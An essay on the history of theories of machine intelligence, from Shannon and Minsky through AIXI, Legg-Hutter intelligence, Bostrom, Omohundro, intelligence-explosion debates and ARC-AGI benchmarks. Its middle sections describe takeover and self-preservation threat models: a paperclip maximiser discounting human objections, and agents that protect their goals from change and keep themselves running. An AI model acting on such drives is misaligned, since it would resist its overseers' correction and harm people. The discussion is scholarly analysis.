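The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles began *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her disbelief at Moravec's surgeon, then tried to explain how anyone had come to find the operation plausible. She traced this belief to the mathematical theory of information that Claude Shannon published in 1948. In Shannon's theory, the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whether somebody shouts it or signals it with a lamp. The theory deliberately ignores a message's meaning and physical form. Shannon was designing telephone systems and warned others against applying the theory too broadly.

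The British physicist Donald MacKay proposed an alternative to Shannon's definition of information at the Macy conferences, where scientists from many fields discussed communication and control between 1946 and 1953. He wanted to define information by the change it makes in whoever receives it. Hayles argued that Shannon's definition won largely because it was easy to measure, while MacKay's would have required measuring what happens inside a listener. People then began to treat information as separate from the body and more important than it. Good's formula for meaning also concerns changes in the listener, which shows that MacKay's approach was still possible, though Good had no way of finding the numbers.

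Moravec could reply that, outside his remarks about the book, he never claimed a mind needs no body, since his patient wakes up in a new one. He and his critics disagree about whether any body will do. In *Appendix K*, the historian Michael Bess objects that a recording of a brain at one moment is like a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth, because a person exists only through years of dealings with a body, a place and other people. Moravec's simulation would go on running, so it is more than a snapshot. But Hayles and Bess have a point about the new body, whose "style, color and material" the patient chooses. Someone whose hunger, tiredness and fear worked differently might soon care about different things, as Dreyfus would have predicted.

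### Minsky's afterword

Marvin Minsky doubted a different part of this picture, the idea that moving a person into a machine means moving a single thing. Vinge's story *True Names* (1981) is about hackers who control a computer network through a dreamlike world of spells and symbols. One of them, an old woman losing her mind, moves herself into the network piece by piece. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) saw nothing impossible in such a life. He wrote that a simulated person could be very much like a real one, because people are already processes running inside machines.

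Minsky held that the many parts of his society of mind mostly cannot understand one another, and that the conscious part steers the rest much as a driver steers a car without knowing how the engine works. He thought that people who say they know what they want but can't quite express it wrongly assume a pure inner self with definite wishes. If Minsky was right, the patient with the button is badly placed to judge whether his simulation is accurate. A copy would also have to reproduce all the parts, including their conflicts, because there is no core to copy instead.

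Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Minsky's afterword with the work of Good, Solomonoff and Vinge among early discussions of an intelligence explosion, and Minsky did warn in it about programs that increase their own powers. He expected people to be tempted to build such programs, partly to avoid having to work out what they wanted. He thought the slightest carelessness in the design could then lead such a program to put its own goals ahead of theirs. Good had hoped that the machine would tell people how to control it, but Minsky doubted that people could specify what it should do with its power. He suggested that anyone granted three wishes by a genie should use the first to find out what to wish for.

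## Formal theories of a superintelligent agent, 2000 to 2026

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine only as one more intelligent than people. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote an equation for how an ideally intelligent agent would choose its actions. In 2007 he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a formula that scores the intelligence of every possible agent. Both equations build on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction.

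### Weighing every program

Solomonoff wanted a general rule for predicting how a sequence will continue. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter (2007) use this example in *Universal Intelligence* to point out that IQ tests reward people for choosing the simplest explanation that fits, which is known as Occam's razor.

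Solomonoff made "simplest" exact by treating each explanation as a computer program, written as a string of 0s and 1s. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Suppose the digits so far are 010101. A five-bit program prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, and a twelve-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 128 to 1. If no other program fits, the probability that the next digit is 0 is 128/129, or about 0.99. If the next digit is 1 instead, it rules out the shorter program.

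Solomonoff induction does this with all programs at once. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. But no computer can carry out the method in full, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet ever will.

### An agent that considers everything

Hutter extended this method from predicting to acting. He used reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts and its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. Hutter's agent, AIXI, starts with a weight for every environment that a program can describe, and environments with shorter descriptions get more weight. It adjusts the weights to fit what has happened so far. Then it considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

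Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best guess is one if the coins are fair, but two if each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time. With coins this biased, AIXI would switch to guessing two after enough tosses. It wouldn't need to be given a rule about biased coins, because the programs it considers from the start include ones for such coins.

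AIXI is a mathematical definition that no computer can run. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a computer could imitate AIXI as closely as desired by looking up its actions in a long enough table. But nobody knows how to work out what the table should contain.

### One score for every agent

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

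Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

Suppose that the shortest program for a guessing game has 3 bits and the shortest for a maze has 10. (Real programs would be longer.) One agent, the guesser, earns the full reward of 1 in the game and nothing in the maze. Another, the maze-runner, does the reverse. If they do equally well everywhere else, only these two environments affect their ranking:

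| | Guessing game (K = 3) | Maze (K = 10) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 2⁻³ × 1 | 2⁻¹⁰ × 0 | 0.125 |
| Maze-runner | 2⁻³ × 0 | 2⁻¹⁰ × 1 | about 0.001 |

The guesser scores higher. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

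Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that did not depend on how others perform. An IQ score compares a person with a population, which would be awkward for machines whose abilities differ enormously and change every year. Universal intelligence gives each agent its own number, so anyone could in principle compare a fly, a person and a program "on a single scale".

AIXI's highest possible score is not evidence that the formula captures intelligence, because AIXI maximises the same sum that the formula computes, and Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. The case for the formula depends on how well it expresses the informal definition. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that turning the definition into a practical test "is not straightforward", because a computer can only approach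 the true value.

### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the programming language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, the reference machine. On a machine with a short built-in command for the maze and none for the guessing game, the maze might take 3 bits and the guessing game 10. The maze-runner's contribution would then become 0.125 and the guesser's about 0.001, although neither agent has changed.

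Any of these machines can run another's programs through a translator. By a well-known theorem, the shortest program for a given output therefore differs in length between two machines by at most the translator's length. This means a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes to Solomonoff's predictions. The limit is much less reassuring for the intelligence score, because seven extra bits of program length divide an environment's weight by 128. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

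In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed how much harm a bad choice of reference machine can do. They built one with a very short program for an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but never gives reward again after the agent first departs from that policy. They called the resulting weights on environments the dogmatic prior.

Suppose this punishing environment starts with about 99 per cent of the weight. An agent considering a forbidden action then expects a reward of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If AIXI expects more than that from obeying, it obeys. It never corrects this belief, because as long as it obeys, the punishing environment produces exactly the same observations as a harmless one. In a prediction task, a dogmatic AIXI might keep getting one digit in three right, even though tossing a coin would get half right.

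An AIXI with bad weights can score close to the minimum on a scale that uses different weights. On a suitable scale, any policy that a computer can follow scores close to the maximum, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the case of AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, which takes no actions at all when its weights are those of the "Gödel prior".

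These machines are contrived, so the results do not refute Legg and Hutter's expectation about simple ones. Defending that expectation would require saying which machines are natural, and there is no accepted answer. In 2010, Markus Müller tried rating each machine by how easily the others could simulate it, but the ratings never settle. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

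Solomonoff's limit on mistaken predictions still holds. AIXI also still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, whichever machine is chosen, though it may never discover that other actions would have been better. Deliberate exploration helps with this. An agent called BayesExp, which explores in this way, eventually does as well on average as its circumstances allow, regardless of its starting weights. But it has to try actions that it has good reason to think disastrous, and an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap also meets that standard.

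*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is strongest when data are missing. A doctor, for example, sees how patients fare on the treatment they received but not how they would have fared on another. Several theories may fit the records equally well, and the shortest isn't necessarily true. Legg and Hutter could correctly answer that an agent has to prefer some theories to others before the evidence is complete, but that doesn't justify giving shorter theories more weight.

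### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) connected such ideal agents with Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field of interest. He expressed the speed of its development in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

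Optimisation power is how much skilled effort goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Once the system does most of the work itself, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence, and the rate of further improvement depends on how recalcitrance changes.

Let intelligence I start at 1, and let optimisation power equal I. The table shows four possibilities, all of which begin with growth of 1 unit a year.

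| Recalcitrance | Equation | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| falls as intelligence rises (1/I) | dI/dt = I² | infinite after one year |
| stays constant (1) | dI/dt = I | about 22,000 |
| rises in step with intelligence (I) | dI/dt = 1 | 11 |
| rises with its square (I²) | dI/dt = 1/I | about 4.6 |

The equation is useful because people who expect an explosion and people who don't can see that they disagree about recalcitrance. Bostrom argued that recalcitrance could well be low once machines reach human level, for instance if much better software could run on hardware people already owned. But he gave no way to measure any of the three quantities. The choice of unit also matters. If intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows at a constant rate, so the same history can look like an explosion on one scale and steady progress on another.

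### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom also argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine has the sole aim of making paperclips and converts everything it can reach into paperclips or factories for making them. The machine would predict that people would object, but would take their objections into account only if they would reduce the number of paperclips.

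AIXI fits this view because its reward comes from outside and the rest of its equation stays the same whatever the reward is for. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that makes all the same calculations but seeks the least reward. It predicts and plans as well as AIXI, yet it has the lowest universal intelligence of any agent. The score therefore measures how well an agent obtains reward, which depends on both its ability and its goal. If Bostrom is right that ability and goals can vary independently, a very capable machine with a goal other than reward could score badly on Legg and Hutter's scale.

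### What symbolic AI had already supplied

Skill at reasoning from ends to means is also what the General Problem Solver was supposed to have. The later theories share several parts with symbolic AI, though they have changed most of them:

| | Symbolic AI | The later formal theories |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | an explicit description or test | an explicit reward or utility function |
| Choice of action | selective search, using heuristics | in AIXI, a search through every possible future |
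| Knowledge | facts and rules, stored apart from the goal | weighted programs, stored apart from the goal |
| The past | actions, with axioms for their effects | actions and observations, with no axioms |
| Computing power | limited, which shapes the theory | unlimited for the ideal agent |
| Comparison | task by task | one number for all tasks |

The orthogonality thesis seems natural when knowledge and goals are separate, because a programmer can replace one without changing the other. If Dreyfus was right that people's concerns guide what they notice, changing a person's final goal would also change his understanding. This is a reason to doubt that the thesis describes people, but it is a thesis about what is possible in principle, so a single machine with separable goals would be enough to support it.

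The sharpest break from Newell and Simon is the assumption of unlimited computing. They had described intelligent action as occurring "within some limits of speed and complexity", and their theory of heuristics explained how a limited mind copes. AIXI needs no heuristics because it can consider every possibility. Legg and Hutter quote Newell and Simon's phrase and call such limits "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. This is a fair point about the word "intelligent", but it leaves out most of what Newell and Simon wanted to explain.

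Legg and Hutter introduce their definition with a sentence from Haugeland about natural intelligence and computer systems having theories of the same form. The definition puts no conditions on what happens inside an agent, and they accept that an absurdly large table of answers would count as intelligent if it worked. They similarly reply to Searle that they don't need understanding if it makes no difference to performance, and that the score will reflect it if it does. The programs in their formula describe environments, not minds. Universal intelligence therefore formalises success without defining thinking. AIXI does specify a way of thinking, but nothing could carry it out.

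### A player outside the game

AIXI also does not model itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" and mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter how he decides. In contrast, somebody can unplug a real machine, and a falling shelf can damage the processor that makes its choices. AIXI cannot include itself among the environments it considers, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

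An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions with the same kind of program that predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that it would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward always copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably certain of the copying rule.

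No program could produce those sequences, however, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. A technical adjustment to the probabilities also lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment. The result shows only that the obvious repair has no general guarantee, not that it fails in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, developed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. It uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what other machines with the same device will do. The agent can then treat agents like itself as part of the world. But it still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement. This gap is important for the theory of an intelligence explosion because a machine improves itself when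 it is too slow or misses good ideas, and these agents have neither problem.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, developed the idea of self-prediction further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent is part of every possible universe it considers, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about others. They illustrate this with two identical copies of an AI that play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other copy does, so standard agents defect and each gets 1. An agent that predicts itself expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

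Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. But the example shows that the place of the self in a theory can change what an agent does. This self also differs from Cassie's, because nobody gives the agent a symbol for itself. Actions and observations alternate in the agent's history, and an entry's position shows whether it is the agent's own act. This supplies the link with action that Perry's shopper lacked until he thought "I".

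### Protecting goals and trusting successors

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered agents that can rewrite themselves. He argued that almost any agent with a goal would try to stay in operation, gather resources and protect the goal from change. His example is an agent that loves books and could let an arsonist alter it so that it enjoyed burning them. Because the agent decides before it is altered, it judges by its present goal and rates a future with burnt books poorly, even though the altered agent would be satisfied.

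This argument is convincing for an agent that consistently judges the future by one fixed standard. Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as an agent that would do better in negotiations if others could see that its goals had changed. The argument applies less clearly to a mind like Minsky's society of agents, which has no single goal by which to judge all the others.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is the closest of these designs to symbolic AI. It starts with axioms describing its own hardware and program, its environment and its goal, and it searches for proofs. When it proves that rewriting part of itself now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search, it makes the change. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs. The design depends on a fact Minsky had used in 1965, that a machine can contain a complete description of itself without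 paradox.

McDermott's complaint about logic applies fully here, because very few useful changes to a program can be proved to help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It changes its own code and checks how well the new version performs on programming tasks.

Proof also faces a difficulty in principle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI described in 2013 and named the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic.

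1. An agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it tries to prove in T that any action is safe if T proves it safe.
4. Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P.
5. So if T could prove what the agent needs about every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

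The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but that successor can approve only one with a still weaker system, so the systems weaken with each generation. Some ways around the obstacle lead to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must ensure that it or one of its successors eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will ensure this, so it leaves the button alone. Every successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

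The obstacle prevents an agent from fully verifying a successor at least as strong in logic as itself. Some researchers had hoped for such a guarantee because a mistake in a superintelligent successor might be impossible to correct. A machine could still improve itself by relying on tests or probabilities, just as people hand over work to others without proving that logic is reliable.

### Perrier's three operators

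In *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (April 2026), Perrier asks what would make a machine the same machine after it had rewritten everything about itself. People identify ordinary software from outside, using version records and digital signatures. If a machine could change its goals, tests and model of itself, there might be nothing fixed left to identify it by. Perrier calls the part that stays fixed during a change the "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

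The paper represents such a machine with three operators, which are rules that turn one state into another:

- The update operator, U, changes the system.
- The difference operator, D, labels the system's parts so that it can tell them apart.
- The self-representation operator, R, builds a description of the system from those labels.

The main test is whether the order of two operations matters. In a simple example, U flips a light switch, and D multiplies "off" by 1 and "on" by 2. Starting from "off", applying D and then U gives 1 × on, while applying U and then D gives 2 × on, so U and D do not commute. Perrier writes the difference between the two orders as [U, D] = UD − DU.

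Perrier's propagation theorem says that if R is built from D and from operators that commute with U, then every term of [U, R] contains [U, D]. If R is D², for example,

[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D].

An update that disturbs the distinctions a system draws normally also disturbs any self-description that depends on them. The system's description of its new state then differs from the result of updating its old description.

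The theorem allows exceptions in which the terms cancel. If R is D² − 3D, "off" gets 1 − 3 = −2 and "on" gets 4 − 6 = −2. The description is then the same for both states, so flipping the switch doesn't change it.

Perrier calls a system class A if its update disturbs every labelled part and its self-description is built from those labels. Perrier compares such systems with the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", and argues that a superintelligence would be class A because it could modify every part of itself. Its identity would then hold only relative to what an observer chose to treat as fixed, and claims that it would keep its values or commitments would also be in doubt.

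The algebra is sound, but it shows less about real machines than this suggests. The light switch, with R equal to D, already meets all the algebraic conditions for class A, though nobody thinks its identity is in question. Since D is the same rule before and after the flip, the non-commuting operators show only that an update moves the system between the states that D labels, not that the machine has rewritten its own way of telling things apart. A defender could redescribe the flip as a change in D, but could do the same for the light switch.

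The step from superintelligence to class A is also doubtful. Bostrom's definition requires superhuman performance, not the ability to change everything at once, and Omohundro's agents would deliberately preserve their goals. Perrier grants that existing systems fall short of class A. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Promptbreeder, a program that rewrites its own instructions, both leave part of their evaluation unchanged. The paper's question is still a good one, because anyone who predicts that a machine will keep its goals through many rewrites should be able to say which part stays the same.

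### Disputes about the explosion

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017) that intelligence is always tied to a situation. He suggested that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. He held that most of what people can do comes from their bodies, upbringing and culture, so improving one brain would achieve little. He also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. In 2019 he proposed his own measure of intelligence.

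Yudkowsky replied that the theorem doesn't matter because the actual world is far more orderly than the average of all possible ones. Solomonoff's weights express the same idea, though Leike and Hutter's results show how much depends on the kind of order one assumes. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people have travelled to the Moon with brains that did not evolve for it. Chollet's stronger point is that the trip took a civilisation with factories and schools, not just a single brain, and that a machine would need access to something similar. This would slow an intelligence explosion, but a machine that could read and trade would already have much of that access.

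Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case that superintelligence is dangerous relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that machines will overtake people concerns general intelligence, the kind people have. Writers typically explain superintelligence as "more of the same", as Erler and Müller observe in *AI as IA* (2025). The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns only skill at finding means to a given end. A person with general intelligence can ask whether an end is worth pursuing, so Müller and Cannon thought that a machine with much more of it could too. A machine that can't may not be superintelligent in the sense that the claim about overtaking people needs.

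The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them the same year. He argued that a machine might be able to think about ethics as well as any philosopher and still not act on its conclusions, because it would judge any proposal to change its goal by the goal it already had. This removes the contradiction between having general intelligence and keeping a fixed final goal, but it doesn't show that such machines are likely. People sometimes change their deepest aims after reflection, and nobody knows whether that is an accident of human brains or something that comes with general intelligence.

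In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad focused on growth. He argued that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that physical limits eventually apply. He also cited evidence that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings. The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the ratio of points won to points lost, with each extra 200 rating points multiplying that ratio by about 3.2. His argument about ideas is much stronger because it concerns the effort needed for each improvement, whatever the scale.

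Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up this argument in "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025). They accepted that research has diminishing returns and asked whether the returns diminish fast enough to prevent progress from accelerating. Once AI does the research, progress speeds up if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, and slows down if it less than doubles it. They thought the evidence made acceleration plausible, but their estimates were uncertain, and they acknowledged that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

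In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion can rest on any capacity that meets two conditions. It must include the ability to create systems with more of the same capacity, and it must be correlated with other capacities people care about, such as skill in science or persuasion. The argument therefore doesn't require a single true scale of intelligence. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent better at designing the next. If skill in medicine tends to rise with skill in design, the machines will get better at medicine too, whether or not either skill counts as intelligence.

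This avoids the problem of the reference machine but does not answer Thorstad's objection, because the argument still requires the 10 per cent increases to continue. It also requires the correlation between abilities to continue. Abilities tended to go together in Spearman's schoolchildren, but not in Evans's program ANALOGY, and machines that people had selected for skill at designing machines might be more like ANALOGY than like the schoolchildren.

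## Learning systems and the scoring of intelligence, 2012 to 2026

Thomas Evans wrote the rules that ANALOGY used to detect a circle inside a triangle. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned how much weight to give each feature of a position, but Samuel chose the features. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a neural network that had learned its own features. Programs in the competition sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The Toronto network missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

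The network started with about 60 million random weights. A training procedure went through more than a million photographs many times, comparing the network's guesses with the right answers and changing each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. By the end, units near the input responded to edges and patches of colour, although nobody had written a rule for either.

Learning systems still relied heavily on people, who had labelled the photographs and taken the categories from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that links nouns by the sort of IS-A relation McDermott had mocked. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) audited ImageNet and a similar collection called Tiny Images, whose WordNet categories included offensive names for people. Her work led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. She also argues that programs that classify people reduce messy, changeable behaviour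 to a single representation, and that nobody can predict such behaviour precisely. Many lenders will not be deterred by the lack of precision, since they only need predictions slightly better than a guess. Her claim about reduction is harder to dismiss, because a network that turns a loan applicant into one number reduces him as thoroughly as a hand-written rule would, and he will find it harder to discover the reasons for the result.

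### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that one pattern recurs throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and this helps at first. Then progress slows, and somebody overtakes them with a general method, search or learning, that uses much more computing power.

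Sutton's cases include chess, where Deep Blue won by massive search, and Go, where programs that combined search with practice against themselves overtook those built on experts' handcrafted knowledge some twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton explained the pattern by the falling price of computing. With a fixed amount of computing, adding knowledge is almost the only way to improve a program, but far more computing becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. He concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

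Sutton's argument is strong against Hayes's plan to write down everyday physics, and against Cyc. It is weaker as a general law, because his examples have a clear measure of success and either unlimited practice or plenty of recordings. A historian deciding between Caesar and Suetonius has neither. Rodney Brooks, who had built robots without a central model, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed to image-recognition networks, whose designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. This saves the network from learning it separately for every position. Sutton had already allowed for that assumption and a few like it, so they differed mainly over how much such help matters.

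Sutton's lesson also concerns only one of symbolic AI's two aims, building programs that perform well. He complained that the defeated chess researchers were bad losers who said that brute force "was not how people played chess". That objection is an excuse if the only aim is to win at chess, but it was central for Newell and Simon, who wanted a theory of human thought.

### Common sense that nobody wrote down

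Language models bear more directly on the older disputes. A language model is a network that learns to continue text. During training, it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the piece that came next in the passage more probable. A network that has learned something about glass will predict what follows "she dropped the glass bottle on the concrete and it" better than one that has learned only grammar.

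In 2012 Hector Levesque, one of Reiter's colleagues in Toronto, and two co-authors proposed a test of such knowledge. One item was "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase but leaves the grammar the same. The box in the pen posed the same problem. Levesque expected the test to require reasoning with a good deal of background knowledge. By 2019 a network with extra training on similar puzzles answered about 90 per cent of the test items correctly, without being given explicit rules about the sizes of objects such as suitcases.

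Dreyfus had said that people do not get their everyday understanding from explicit rules and that programmers would never finish writing such rules. The success of language models, after decades of work on Cyc, is good evidence for the second claim and fits the first. It is also strong evidence against the view, which he sometimes held himself, that his argument excludes all digital computers. A follower of Dreyfus can answer that the models learned what is relevant from text written by people with bodies, who had already noticed what mattered. That is true, but it explains where the ability came from and does not show that the machine lacks it.

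Language models also partly achieve one of McCarthy's goals. He wanted a program that a person could tell about a trick in checkers without knowing how the program worked. Someone can now explain the trick to a language model in English and ask it to use the advice. The model may apply the advice badly, but nobody has to translate the advice into logic first.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

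A program that has read most of the internet may do well on a test because it has met the questions before. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet therefore separated skill from intelligence. As Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the argument, developers can buy skill with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. Leaving out some refinements, a system's score on one task is

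skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two programs reach the same level at a new game. Each starts with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 100 units of practice and the other 900. The first has divided its skill by 200 and the second by 1,000, so the first scores five times as high.

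Deep Blue does badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess, and on Chollet's because its builders supplied so much of what it needed. Chollet defined his quantities in terms of the lengths of the shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter had, so nobody can calculate them exactly. He therefore offered a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must supply the missing half of another pair, much as ANALOGY did with Evans's drawings. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together and can be counted.

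### Two scores on one day

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with something like the full range of human abilities, though definitions vary. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, defines it, following Chollet, as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

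Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, published on 3 September 2026, reported two very different scores for OpenAI's new model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the details. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it has written for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden working between requests and compress long conversations so that they still fit. Testers also varied the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it works on a problem before it acts.

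| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with the adapter and no reasoning effort, scored 34 points higher than its own best result in the Standard harness. The article also admits that TNW's launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the figures came from different harnesses.

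Even on a single day, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on what counts as part of Astra. It is 62.7 per cent if only the model and its notes count, and 99.9 per cent if the working preserved between moves counts too. McCarthy and Hayes had noticed that whether a man "can" do something similarly depends on whether the boundary between him and the rest of the world is drawn at the muscles or at the nerves. Both boundaries for Astra are valid. ARC Prize prefers the first for comparing companies' models, because every model then plays under the same conditions. The second seems closer to the human case, since people do not lose their train of thought after every move.

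ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With the adapter and at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. This comparison covers only part of Chollet's ratio, because it counts actions in the game but not the enormous amount of training beforehand. The games are meant to be so unfamiliar that this training does not help, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check what the training contained. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra is an AGI, and noted that its games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of life.

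### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI by what a person already knows and can do. A machine must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this exact, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing correlations between mental tests. The model has Spearman's general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, gave each 10 per cent of the marks, and adapted questions from tests for people.

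| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
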